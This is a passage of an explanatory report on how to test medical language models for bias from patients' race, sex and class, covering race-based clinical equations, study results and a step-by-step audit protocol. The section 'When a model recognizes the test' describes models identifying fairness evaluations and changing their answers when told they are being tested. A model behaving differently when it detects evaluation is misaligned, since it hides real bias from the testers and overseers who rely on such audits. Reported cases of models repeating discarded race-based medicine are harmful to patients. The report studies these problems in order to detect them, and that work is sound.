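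Group membership may also be only a proxy for something the doctor could ask about. Suppose that in both groups the disease affects 20% of people who worked with a certain chemical and 1% of everyone else. If 47% of group A and 5% of group B did such work, the group averages are about 10% and 2%, as before. After the finding, the probability is 56% for anyone who worked with the chemical and 5% for anyone who did not, so a doctor who knows about the exposure learns nothing more from the patient's group. A doctor who goes by group would scan every patient in group A, including the half who do not need it, and would miss the exposed patients in group B.

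Race is often a proxy for ancestry, exposure or access to care. It may be somewhat informative when nobody has measured those things, but it adds much less when a vignette already states them. Sex is harder to replace with other details, because it often directly affects which diseases and risks are possible.

A model also needs accurate base rates before it can use them properly, and there is little evidence that models have them. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues found stereotyped patients in cases written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They compared these patients with US statistics for 18 conditions. The share of patients from at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models usually exaggerated the share of whichever sex had the disease more often.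 In a sample of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group but never referred to actual figures.

Errors of that size matter because if Black patients make up 40% of real cases of a disease and 60% of the cases a model generates, the model has overstated their risk relative to everyone else by a factor of 2.25. But Docking and colleagues did not test whether the models use the same exaggerated rates when diagnosing patients. The pattern also varies by disease. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* found no overrepresentation of Black or Hispanic patients in cancer cases from three chatbots.

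### Race in kidney and lung equations

Doctors have already argued about whether medical formulas should take a patient's race into account. They estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The 2009 version of the standard US equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Suppose a clinic refers patients to a specialist when the estimate falls below 30. A White patient with an estimate of 27 would be referred, but a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same creatinine level, would get an estimate of 31 and would not be.

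*Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* calls the higher estimates erroneous and says they could delay specialist referral and transplantation. The equation's developers removed race from it after a national task force reviewed it. The hospital group Mass General Brigham reclassified one in three of its Black patients after it adopted a race-free equation, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*. Researchers have also begun to consider cystatin C, another substance in the blood, as an alternative to creatinine.

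Lung function is a less clear case. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and doctors compare the reading with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for calculating that value set it lower for Black patients. If Black patients' lower average readings come from pollution or hazardous work, those equations treat lung damage as normal and can delay a diagnosis. The main American and European lung societies now recommend a single equation that gives four racial groups equal weight.

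*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that an average of this kind still contains an assumption about race. For Black adults, the new equation moves the expected value 62% of the way to the value for White adults. That would be correct if harmful exposures and social conditions caused 62% of the gap. An earlier study led by Adibi estimated their share at 26%, though such a study can count only the factors it measured.

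The right equation may also depend on what it is used for. In 1978, a US workplace rule on cotton dust required an adjustment for race so that employers would not turn away Black applicants because of low lung-function readings. In a clinic, the same adjustment makes a sick Black patient look healthier.

Comparing how well the equations predict illness does not show which one to use either. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately bad equation that gives everyone the same expected reading, whatever their age or height. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 for predicting death within ten years, compared with 0.64 for the new equation and 0.60 for the race-specific one. It probably did well because lung function falls with age, and old people are more likely to die.

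By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from their equations for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had refused to remove it from equations for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups. Opinion outside the societies is also divided. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 40% preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28% preferred the new one without race. Among 66 US lung specialists, 9% preferred the race-specific equations and 64% the new one. Three-quarters of the 994 adults were comfortable with race in medical calculators, but fewer than half were comfortable with postal codes, which some developers use as a substitute.

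### Models that repeated discarded claims

Language models learn from old textbooks and web pages as well as current ones, so they can repeat formulas that medicine has dropped. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Some questions were based on the false beliefs that Hoffman's team had tested on medical trainees.

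All four chatbots wrongly said that skin thickness differs between Black and White people, but correctly denied any difference in brain size. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the race-based kidney equation even when the question did not mention race. Race-based answers about lung capacity appeared only when the question was about a Black man or woman. The errors often appeared in only some of the five runs, so a single run could have missed them.

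In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Google researchers Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) put the same nine questions to their medical model, Med-PaLM 2. The model answered correctly about lung capacity and brain size, but it repeated the claim about skin and recommended kidney calculators that include race. Five physicians and five health equity experts rated each answer for bias. Only one person in each group flagged the answer about skin, and most raters did not flag the kidney calculators, so human review can evidently miss well-documented errors.

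Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how strongly race affected three language models' estimates of kidney function. They invented 20,000 patients, asked each model to estimate the patients' kidney function from age, sex, race and creatinine, and fitted the standard equation to the answers. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 in GPT-4, almost the same as the discarded value of 1.159. It was 1.227 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 1.008 in Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones, but the same method would work on them.

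A tester can call this difference an error, because the profession has agreed that the same blood result should give the same estimate whatever the patient's race.

### Poverty and the standard of care

With class, the difficulty is mostly with the second premise, that only clinical facts matter. Suppose an uninsured man who cannot afford to miss work describes signs of a blood clot in his leg. One chatbot tells him he needs a scan today, explains how to ask the hospital for financial help and mentions that a cheaper generic drug may be available. Another suggests that he rest the leg for a few days because scans are expensive. Both take his poverty into account, but the first helps him get the care he needs, while the second lowers the standard of care.

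A tester can separate the two by deciding in advance what has to stay the same for rich and poor patients. These would normally include the urgency, the diagnoses to rule out, the tests and treatments that guidelines call for, and the warnings. The place, cost, timing and wording can vary. The prompt that set minimum facts for smokers worked in a similar way.

Giving every patient the same advice can also be a mistake. A chatbot that tells a homeless patient to keep insulin in the fridge is giving advice the patient cannot follow. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical models, instructs graders to fault answers that stereotype, as well as advice that is clearly inapplicable or unsafe given the patient's "socioeconomic context". Graders can choose "maybe" when they cannot tell.

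The hardest cases are those in which the patient really can't afford the best treatment. A good answer would then describe both the best option and the affordable one, so that the patient can decide. If the model leaves out the better treatment, the choice is based on a guess about the patient's finances, and the patient may never learn that a better treatment exists.

This distinction helps interpret some of the earlier results. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended more imaging for high-income patients with the same symptoms, which changes the standard of care. Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency for children without stable housing, which may have been due to the difficulty of coming back later or to an alarming word in the prompt. A tester would need a reference answer to tell which explanation is right.

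### Sorting cases before the test

All this suggests that testers should sort their counterfactual pairs into three kinds before they run a model:

| Role of identity | Example | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Kidney function in a Black and a White patient with the same blood result | A different answer, beyond the instability floor |
| Relevant, with an agreed direction | Isotretinoin for acne in a man and in a woman who could become pregnant | The same answer, or a change in the wrong direction |
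| Disputed | Fracture risk in a Black and a White patient | Neither; the tester reports the difference separately |

The agreed direction matters because a blanket exemption would excuse disparities that the test should find. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists such directions for its testing software. For patients with limited English, the list allows more referrals and earlier follow-up, but not fewer referrals or later follow-up. It allows no exemption for insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency. It also allows none for age, because hospitals both under-triage older patients and overtreat people at the end of life, and accepting either direction would excuse one of those harms. The team chose the directions without clinicians and has not yet used the list to produce results.

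Testers should fix the list before they see any answers, because it is easy to find a medical excuse for a difference afterwards. They should also ask more than one kind of expert. When Pfohl and colleagues had raters compare pairs of questions, health equity experts were more likely than physicians to think the ideal answers differed. A changed answer is informative only once someone has judged whether it should change. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if Med-PaLM 2's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, there was no clear relationship between differences in the model's answers and reported bias.

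A company could abuse the "disputed" label by applying it to every case its model fails. Publishing the list and the number of disputed pairs would make this easier to spot.

Pairs where identity is relevant and pairs where it is irrelevant also need separate scores. A model that ignores identity gets every irrelevant pair right and every relevant pair wrong, and an average would hide this. Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks on this principle, each with 1,000 questions where groups warrant different answers and 1,000 where they do not.

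### Hiding identity

The simplest remedy for bias is to delete the patient's identity before the model sees the case. This can work when two cases differ only in identity details that shouldn't affect the advice. In EQUITRIAGE, Gemini-3-Flash almost stopped changing its triage scores when the researchers removed the patient's name, age and gender.

Deleting demographic details is less reliable with real records. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research showing that race is detectable from notes even after redaction, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite models that predict race from chest X-rays in which people can't see it. A model may also assume the missing detail. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes checking for this by giving models cases that omit the patient's sex and asking them to name it.

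Hiding identity also does harm when identity is relevant. A model that is not told the patient could be pregnant cannot warn her about isotretinoin. In the invented example, if the two groups are equally large, a model that is not told the patient's group has to start from the average risk of 6%. The finding raises that to 24%, so the model would recommend a scan for everyone with the finding, including patients whose real risk is 9%.

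### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

A developer can instead leave the details in and tell the model to disregard those that don't matter. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tried this in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* with two epilepsy cases and six models, running each version ten times. In the diagnostic case, the patient had had three seizure-like episodes and normal test results. One version described a male banker from Texas, and the other an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes who "smells terrible". The added instruction was to consider the most likely diagnosis after removing all irrelevant facts. The table shows how often each model gave epilepsy as the main diagnosis, which the researchers counted as correct.

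| Model | Banker, no prompt | Woman, no prompt | Banker, with prompt | Woman, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| All six | 58% | 13% | 68% | 42% |

The prompt raised overall accuracy from 36% to 55% and narrowed the average gap from 45 points to 27. Most of that improvement came from Gemini and GPT-5.2. In the other four models combined, accuracy rose only from about 29% to 32.5% and the gap narrowed from 42.5 points to 40. In the second case, about whether to change a patient's medication, accuracy rose from 51% to 63% and the gap fell from 25 points to 8, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy for the affluent man dropped from 100% to 70%.

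Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each version had only ten runs. Bhansali and colleagues describe the gap as socioeconomic, but the patients also differed in sex, national origin and hygiene, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of class. Sex may also be relevant to the diagnosis, because functional seizures, which resemble epilepsy but have a different cause, are more common in women. That could justify a somewhat lower probability of epilepsy, but hardly a fall from 70% to 0%.

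The prompt also left each model to judge which facts were irrelevant, which is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues found that prompts meant to reduce bias can make models worse at recognising real differences. Singh and colleagues tried rewriting the patient's account before the model answered, which similarly risks losing relevant facts.

### Asking the model to consider equity

Some guidance on medical AI recommends telling models to reason with attention to diversity, equity and inclusion. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, tested 47 models for side effects of this instruction. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four medical question sets, first as written and then with one of three kinds of added sentence: a request for attention to equity, neutral advice about careful reasoning,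 or irrelevant nonsense.

With the equity sentence, 33.1% of answers mentioned a demographic attribute that was not in the question, up from 0.7% without it. The rate rose in all 47 models. The nonsense sentence left the rate at 0.7%, so the increase did not come from simply adding an instruction. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the equity sentence.

Most of these additions were harmless. In 91% of cases the model made a general statement about a population without assigning the attribute to the patient, and accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. But the researchers judged that the added material changed the answer in 2.4% of responses, nearly always to a wrong one. In one question, a 40-year-old woman had a painless swelling in her neck and symptoms of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly chose silent thyroiditis until the researchers added the equity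 sentence. It then considered disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women", though nothing in the question indicated her race, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

The 2.4% is hard to reconcile with a loss of only 0.8 points. Either the equity sentence also corrected some answers, or the model used to judge the responses wrongly attributed to it some mistakes that would have happened anyway. The study also measured only harms. Equity prompts are meant to help patients who face real barriers to care, and exam questions that leave out demographics cannot test whether they do.

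### Training on sorted pairs

Developers could also build the sorting into training instead of relying on a prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference affected what a correct response required. For pairs where it did not, they trained the model to answer both versions equally well.

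The researchers judged quality with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. It gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White or male person. So the researchers swapped the demographic words in one set of answers and scored both sets under the same prompt, which meant any remaining difference in scores had to come from the answers themselves. They report that this reduced differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and that the models still adapted their answers when identity was relevant. Ordinary training with the reward model had increased the differences between groups.

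The method needs a label for every pair, so a developer would have to take a side on disputed cases or leave them out of training.

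## How to test a medical model for cue effects

Once testers have sorted their cases, the next step is to measure the instability floor.

### How often a model changes its own answer

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often clinical agents act differently when the case stays the same. These agents are models that work through a case in steps and take actions such as ordering tests. The team's software, FairMedAgent, takes an agent from triage through testing, admission and prescribing to the final notes. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing a word and recorded six yes-or-no actions per run. For each action, comparing every pair of a case's ten runs gives 45 comparisons, or 4,320 across all cases and actions. The main agent, which its software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, acted differently in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

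The researchers repeated this with five other models. The table shows the main agent and the models with the lowest and highest floors.

| Action | Qwen3 4B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 0% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 1.3% | 2.5% | 11.1% |
| Refer to another service | 0% | 7.5% | 44.4% |
| Assign high urgency | 0% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| Admit to hospital | 3.5% | 14.2% | 31.2% |
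| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 10.4% | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| All six actions | 2.5% | 8.7% | 23.7% |

Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini are almost the same size but have different floors, so a tester can't use the floor of a similar model. The tester also needs a separate floor for each action. If changing the patient's race flipped 10% of the main agent's answers, that rate would be far above its floor for intensive care but well below its floor for controlled drugs.

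A vague question can also cause a high floor. The researchers gave the agents no criteria for when to advise caution with controlled drugs, so some of the variation may come from agents interpreting the instruction differently.

Most of the instability came from a few difficult decisions. The main agent made the same choice all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action. The estimated floor therefore depends heavily on which cases a tester includes. An earlier version with only four cases gave a floor of 13.6%.

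Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time, eliminated the variation in three of the four models the team ran on its own computer. The fourth still changed 2.7% of its answers, and a model on a commercial service changed 2.3%. But if the product runs at a higher temperature, a test at zero doesn't test the model as it is used. Suppose a model would admit the White patient in 30% of runs and the Black patient in 40%. If it always gave its more likely answer, it would admit neither, and the test would miss the difference.

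### Why a flip rate close to the floor proves little

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a model can be unfair even when its flip rate is about equal to the floor. Let *p* be the probability that the model admits the White patient in a case and *q* the probability that it admits the Black patient.

- Two runs of the White version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the Black version with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). These are the floors for the two versions.
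- The average of the two floors is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), or *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².
- One run of each version disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), or *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. This is the expected flip rate.
- Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which is (*q* − *p*)².

The expected flip rate is therefore the average floor plus the square of the effect. Suppose the model admits White patients with probability 0.30 and Black patients with probability 0.40. The floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45, and the flip rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.46. The model admits ten more Black patients than White patients in every 100, but the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average floor. A tester would need about 19,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that one point, even if the tester knew the floor exactly.

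Measuring the floor on only one version makes the comparison worse. Here the White version's floor is 42%, so the excess would appear to be four points. If the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.70, the flip rate would still be 46%, but the White version's floor would be 48%, putting the flip rate below the floor despite the same ten-point effect.

In the large pain study, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the model with a different random seed, but by a median of only half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no decision, a shift of 7 percentage points in the probability of a yes in every case would produce an excess of that size, because 0.07² is about 0.005. The study's reassuring evidence therefore comes from its direct estimates of the differences between patients, not from the closeness of these two rates.

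### Testing the direction of the flips

A signed test uses the direction of each flip, which a flip rate discards. In the example, the model admits only the Black patient in 28% of pairs (0.70 × 0.40) and only the White patient in 18% (0.30 × 0.60). McNemar's test ignores the pairs with matching answers and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than chance would explain. It requires no estimate of the floor and only one run of each version per case.

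The number of cases depends on the share of pairs that disagree (0.46) and the difference between the two directions (0.10). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold, the standard calculation is:

*n* = [1.96 × √0.46 + 0.84 × √(0.46 − 0.10²)]² ÷ 0.10² = 1.893² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 360

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. So about 360 independent cases are enough for the signed test, compared with 19,500 for the flip rate. The exact version of McNemar's test needs somewhat more cases because it has noticeably less power than the standard version, according to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*.

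A signed test can still miss effects that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases, using the main agent's real answer rates as a starting point:

| Simulated effect of the cue | Flip rate | Average floor | Tests that found a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Up to 10 points higher in every case | 12.2% | 11.5% | 94.4% |
| Up to 10 points higher in half the cases and lower in the other half | 11.7% | 11.1% | 5.2% |

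In the last row, the cue changes the probability of an action in most cases, but the signed test almost never detects it. This could happen in practice if a model treated chest pain as less serious in women and abdominal pain as less serious in men. A tester who suspects such a pattern should name the groups of cases in advance and test each group separately, or run both versions of every case many times. With the second option, distinguishing a 30% probability from a 40% probability in a single case takes about 360 runs of each version.

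### Effects of the test itself

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined how much the form of a test affects its result. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each area had 12 base cases, which appeared under 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

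The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In triage, the average urgency rating was 0.003 points higher for Black patients than for White patients, with a confidence interval from 0.015 lower to 0.021 higher. This is strong evidence against a meaningful average difference in these 12 cases. The evidence on triage rankings is much weaker because the study could reliably detect only shifts of at least 0.23 places, more than three times the largest ranking penalty in the charity study.

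List order affected rankings about as much as the patients' or applicants' identities did. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data can't establish which of the two effects is larger. A tester who always listed the White patient first could easily mistake the effect of position for an effect of race.

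The researchers also nearly reported a false effect of wording. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of job applications, Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and White names 3.43. They then found that their schedule for assigning names had paired Black names with weaker applications. After they gave every application an equal mix of names, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

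A similar accident spoiled the small demographic pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues. The model declined one of the reference requests, so the researchers sent it again with an added explanation. As a result, for two of the six actions, the pilot compared different prompts as well as different patients. The pilot also shows the value of rerunning an unchanged case. In the largest demographic comparison, with a Black woman on public insurance, 6 of 24 answers changed. That might have looked like a finding without the unchanged rerun, in which 5 answers changed.

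### When a model recognizes the test

A test is valid only if the product treats the test cases as it would treat real patients. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the request had listed one application under four names, one for each race, the models identified it as a fairness test every time when choosing from a multiple-choice list and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

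The models recognized the test partly because they saw near-identical cases together. Even when the four versions differed only in a detail such as a hobby, the models called the task a fairness test 89% of the time. They ranked the near-identical applications equally in both conditions, so those rankings can't show whether the models are biased.

The multiple-choice question also led models to choose "fairness test". When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, models chose that answer for 70% of the lists, but also for 74% of similar lists with no demographic contrast. When models answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised lists and for none of the applications shown alone. A medical test that presents one patient per session is therefore probably much harder for models to recognize than a side-by-side comparison.

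A model may still recognize that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one test transcript and one real one, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. However, these models were asked to look for tests and may not do so unprompted.

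An experiment that did not use medical or demographic questions gives direct evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change its answers. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Many models shifted their estimates towards the side that would benefit the cause. When a sentence was added saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, this bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

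If a medical model became similarly careful when it noticed a fairness test, the test would understate the bias that patients encounter. A null result would then be weak evidence that the model is unbiased, and a gap that appeared even though the model recognized the test would be more worrying. But a test could also overstate the bias, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

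Testers can check whether recognizing the test affects the model's answers by running some pairs with the added sentence, which tells the model it is being tested, and some without it. If the sentence changes the gap between patients, the main result is reliable only to the extent that the model doesn't recognize the test without it. If the gap doesn't change, either recognition makes no difference or the model had already recognized the test.

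### Rules from the disputes over clinician studies

The arguments over experiments on clinicians have already exposed most of the other mistakes a tester could make.

| Problem in the clinician studies | Rule for testing a model |
|---|---|
| Two actresses played all the Black women in the 1999 chest pain experiment | Use several names or voices per group and give every group the same cases |
| A low referral rate for one group looked like separate effects of race and sex | Choose the interactions to test in advance and publish the rate for every combination |
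| Reporters read an odds ratio of 0.6 as "40% less likely" | Report both percentages and the risk difference |
| Small studies treated a non-significant gap as no gap | Fix an equivalence margin before collecting data |
| Readers could not tell a fair result from an insensitive test | Plant a disparity of known size and check that the test finds it |
| Many doctors judged the same few patients | Treat the case, not the answer, as the unit of analysis |

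The first rule is easy to follow with language models. A study that uses only one name per group can mistake a reaction to Greg Baker for a reaction to White men. Suppose a model's responses to individual names vary by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to race. With one name per group, this variation alone gives the estimated racial gap a standard error, or typical chance error, of 2.8 points. With ten names per group, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

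Detecting interactions between cues takes larger samples. A tester needs about four times as many cases to detect that a racial gap is 5 points wider among women than among men as to detect an average racial gap of 5 points. If that is too expensive, the tester can publish the estimate for each combination with its confidence interval. The tester should not search every combination afterwards and present the largest gap as the result.

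An equivalence margin should reflect the harm a difference could do. A gap of 5 percentage points may be tolerable in how often a chatbot suggests a routine appointment, but not in how often it recognizes a heart attack.

Researchers can check how small a gap a test reliably finds by adding artificial gaps of known size to the data. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They measured a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test could not distinguish it from zero.

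### Why 100 reruns are not 100 clinicians

In some ways, a model is easier to test than a group of doctors. A tester can measure its inconsistency directly. A test of a single product also doesn't need a representative sample of decision-makers, because every patient who uses the product gets the same model.

Comparing a model with clinicians fails when testers count each rerun of the model as a separate participant. A hundred doctors differ in training and habits, so their answers show how doctors vary, whereas rerunning a model 100 times is more like asking one doctor the same question 100 times and erasing the doctor's memory each time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating such answers as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

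Suppose a cue raises admissions by 10 points on average, but the effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points, and answers within each case are as noisy as in the earlier example.

| Design | Pairs of answers | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 cases, one run of each version | 1,600 | 1.7 points |
| 16 cases, 100 runs of each version | 1,600 | 3.0 points |
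| 16 cases, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 2.5 points |

If the tester treated the 1,600 pairs from 16 cases as independent, they would calculate a standard error of about 1.7 points instead of 3.0. Reruns reduce the noise within each case, but they can't show how the model would respond to a seventeenth case. This kind of error seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The usual remedy is to average the reruns within each case and then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between cases.

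A tester can run a model with dozens of prompts and settings in an afternoon and report the most striking result, which makes it easier to find false effects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends listing in advance all the comparisons that the statistical correction will cover.

### A protocol for one product

Suppose a hospital's website has a chatbot that reads a patient's message and recommends either emergency care or something less urgent. The hospital wants to know whether the chatbot misses more emergencies in Black patients than in White patients. The chatbot and all the numbers below are invented.

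1. Fix the configuration. Record the model version, system prompt, temperature, memory settings and answer format, and test through the same interface that patients use. Rerun a few cases at the end to check that nothing has changed.

2. Write down the main question and the margin before collecting any answers. Here the main result is the racial gap in the share of emergencies that the chatbot sends to the emergency department. The hospital's doctors decide that a gap of 3 percentage points would be too large. The team also plans to estimate whether the gap differs between women and men, and labels every other comparison as exploratory.

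3. Collect cases and sort them. Use the wording of real messages, with identifying details removed, so that the cases resemble ordinary use. Doctors set a reference answer for each one and exclude from the main test any case where race might legitimately affect the answer.

4. Prepare the cues. The chatbot sees the name on a patient's account, so the main test uses ten names for each combination of race and sex, spread evenly over the cases. Ask the model in separate sessions which group each name suggests, because a name it doesn't associate with a group can't test its reaction to that group. Repeat the test on a smaller set with race stated and, if possible, with messages in different dialects, since Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues can give different results. Include an irrelevant detail, such as eye colour, as a control for adding any text at all.

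5. Measure the floor under both versions. The team runs 40 cases ten times with a White patient's name and ten times with a Black patient's name, for 800 answers. The chatbot changes its own answer in 8.1% of the paired reruns, averaged over the two versions. These repeated runs also give a first indication of whether the cue has opposite effects in different cases.

6. Calculate the number of cases. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 3 points if there is really no gap, the team needs about (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.08 ÷ 0.03² = 760 emergencies. It collects 800, which also gives it a better than 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points.

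7. Run the test. Put each version in a new session, mix the two versions in random order and save every answer. Add the sentence about an evaluation to a separate sample of pairs. In another sample, ask the model in its own words what the request was for, and include some genuine patient messages for comparison.

8. Check the analysis before looking at the result. Shuffle the race labels within each pair, which removes any real gap, and confirm that the analysis finds a difference no more than about 5% of the time. Then plant a 3-point gap in the shuffled data by changing some of the answers, and confirm that the analysis usually finds it. To check the whole test, run a copy of the chatbot with an instruction to treat Black patients' complaints as less urgent.

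9. Compare the answers case by case. The team gets these results:

| | Black patient sent to emergency department | Black patient given less urgent advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patient sent to emergency department | 675 | 45 | 720 |
| White patient given less urgent advice | 21 | 59 | 80 |
| Total | 696 | 104 | 800 |

10. Report the percentages, the gap and its uncertainty. The chatbot missed 10.0% of emergencies in White patients and 13.0% in Black patients, a gap of 3.0 points with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 5.0. Chance would rarely split the 66 flips as unevenly as 45 to 21 (P is about 0.005). The 90% interval used for the equivalence test runs from 1.3 to 4.7, so the team can't claim that the gap is within its margin. The flip rate is 8.25%, almost the same as the floor of 8.1%, and a tester who compared only those two figures would have missed the problem.

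11. Look for a single cause. Remove each name in turn to see whether one of them produces the gap, and do the same for each type of complaint. If the gap comes mostly from chest pain, the hospital knows where to start, but it should confirm the pattern on new cases because it found it by searching.

12. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the system prompt or the interface. If the hospital tries to fix the gap, it should use new cases for the retest, because a developer can tune a chatbot to pass the 800 it has already seen.

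## What regulators require and what cue tests could add

The hospital in the example above chose to test its chatbot. As of December 2026, US federal law would not have required that test, although one rule comes close to requiring it.

### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in healthcare that receives federal money. The current regulations, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), prohibit a "covered entity" from using "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Covered entities include hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers that receive funds from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The tools include anything these entities use to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart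 to a language model.

Since May 2025, covered entities have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure one of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These duties fall on the hospital that uses a tool, not the company that sells it. The hospital must comply whether or not the developer is also liable, according to *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

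The rule doesn't define "reasonable efforts". HHS's civil rights office explained the phrase in a January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. The office would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It would also consider what the developer had disclosed, whether the hospital had customized the tool, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.

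The letter suggests, among other things, what is in effect a cue test. Before a hospital starts to use a tool, its staff could check whether the output varies with the tool's measurements of race, sex, age or disability. The letter's example of the old kidney equation also compares the two halves of a counterfactual pair. A hospital that still uses the equation must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients marked "Black" do not lose referrals they would have received if marked "non-Black". But the test is only a suggestion, and a hospital could meet its duties in other ways.

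The rule also fits a calculator better than a language model. The kidney equation has a variable for race, whereas a chatbot reads whatever the patient writes. If the hospital gives the model a record that states the patient's race, race is clearly an input. It is less clear that a name or a dialect "measures" race, so a hospital might argue that it had nothing to identify. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. The regulations also define national origin to include a group's linguistic characteristics, so giving worse advice to patients who write in a certain way could be national origin discrimination.

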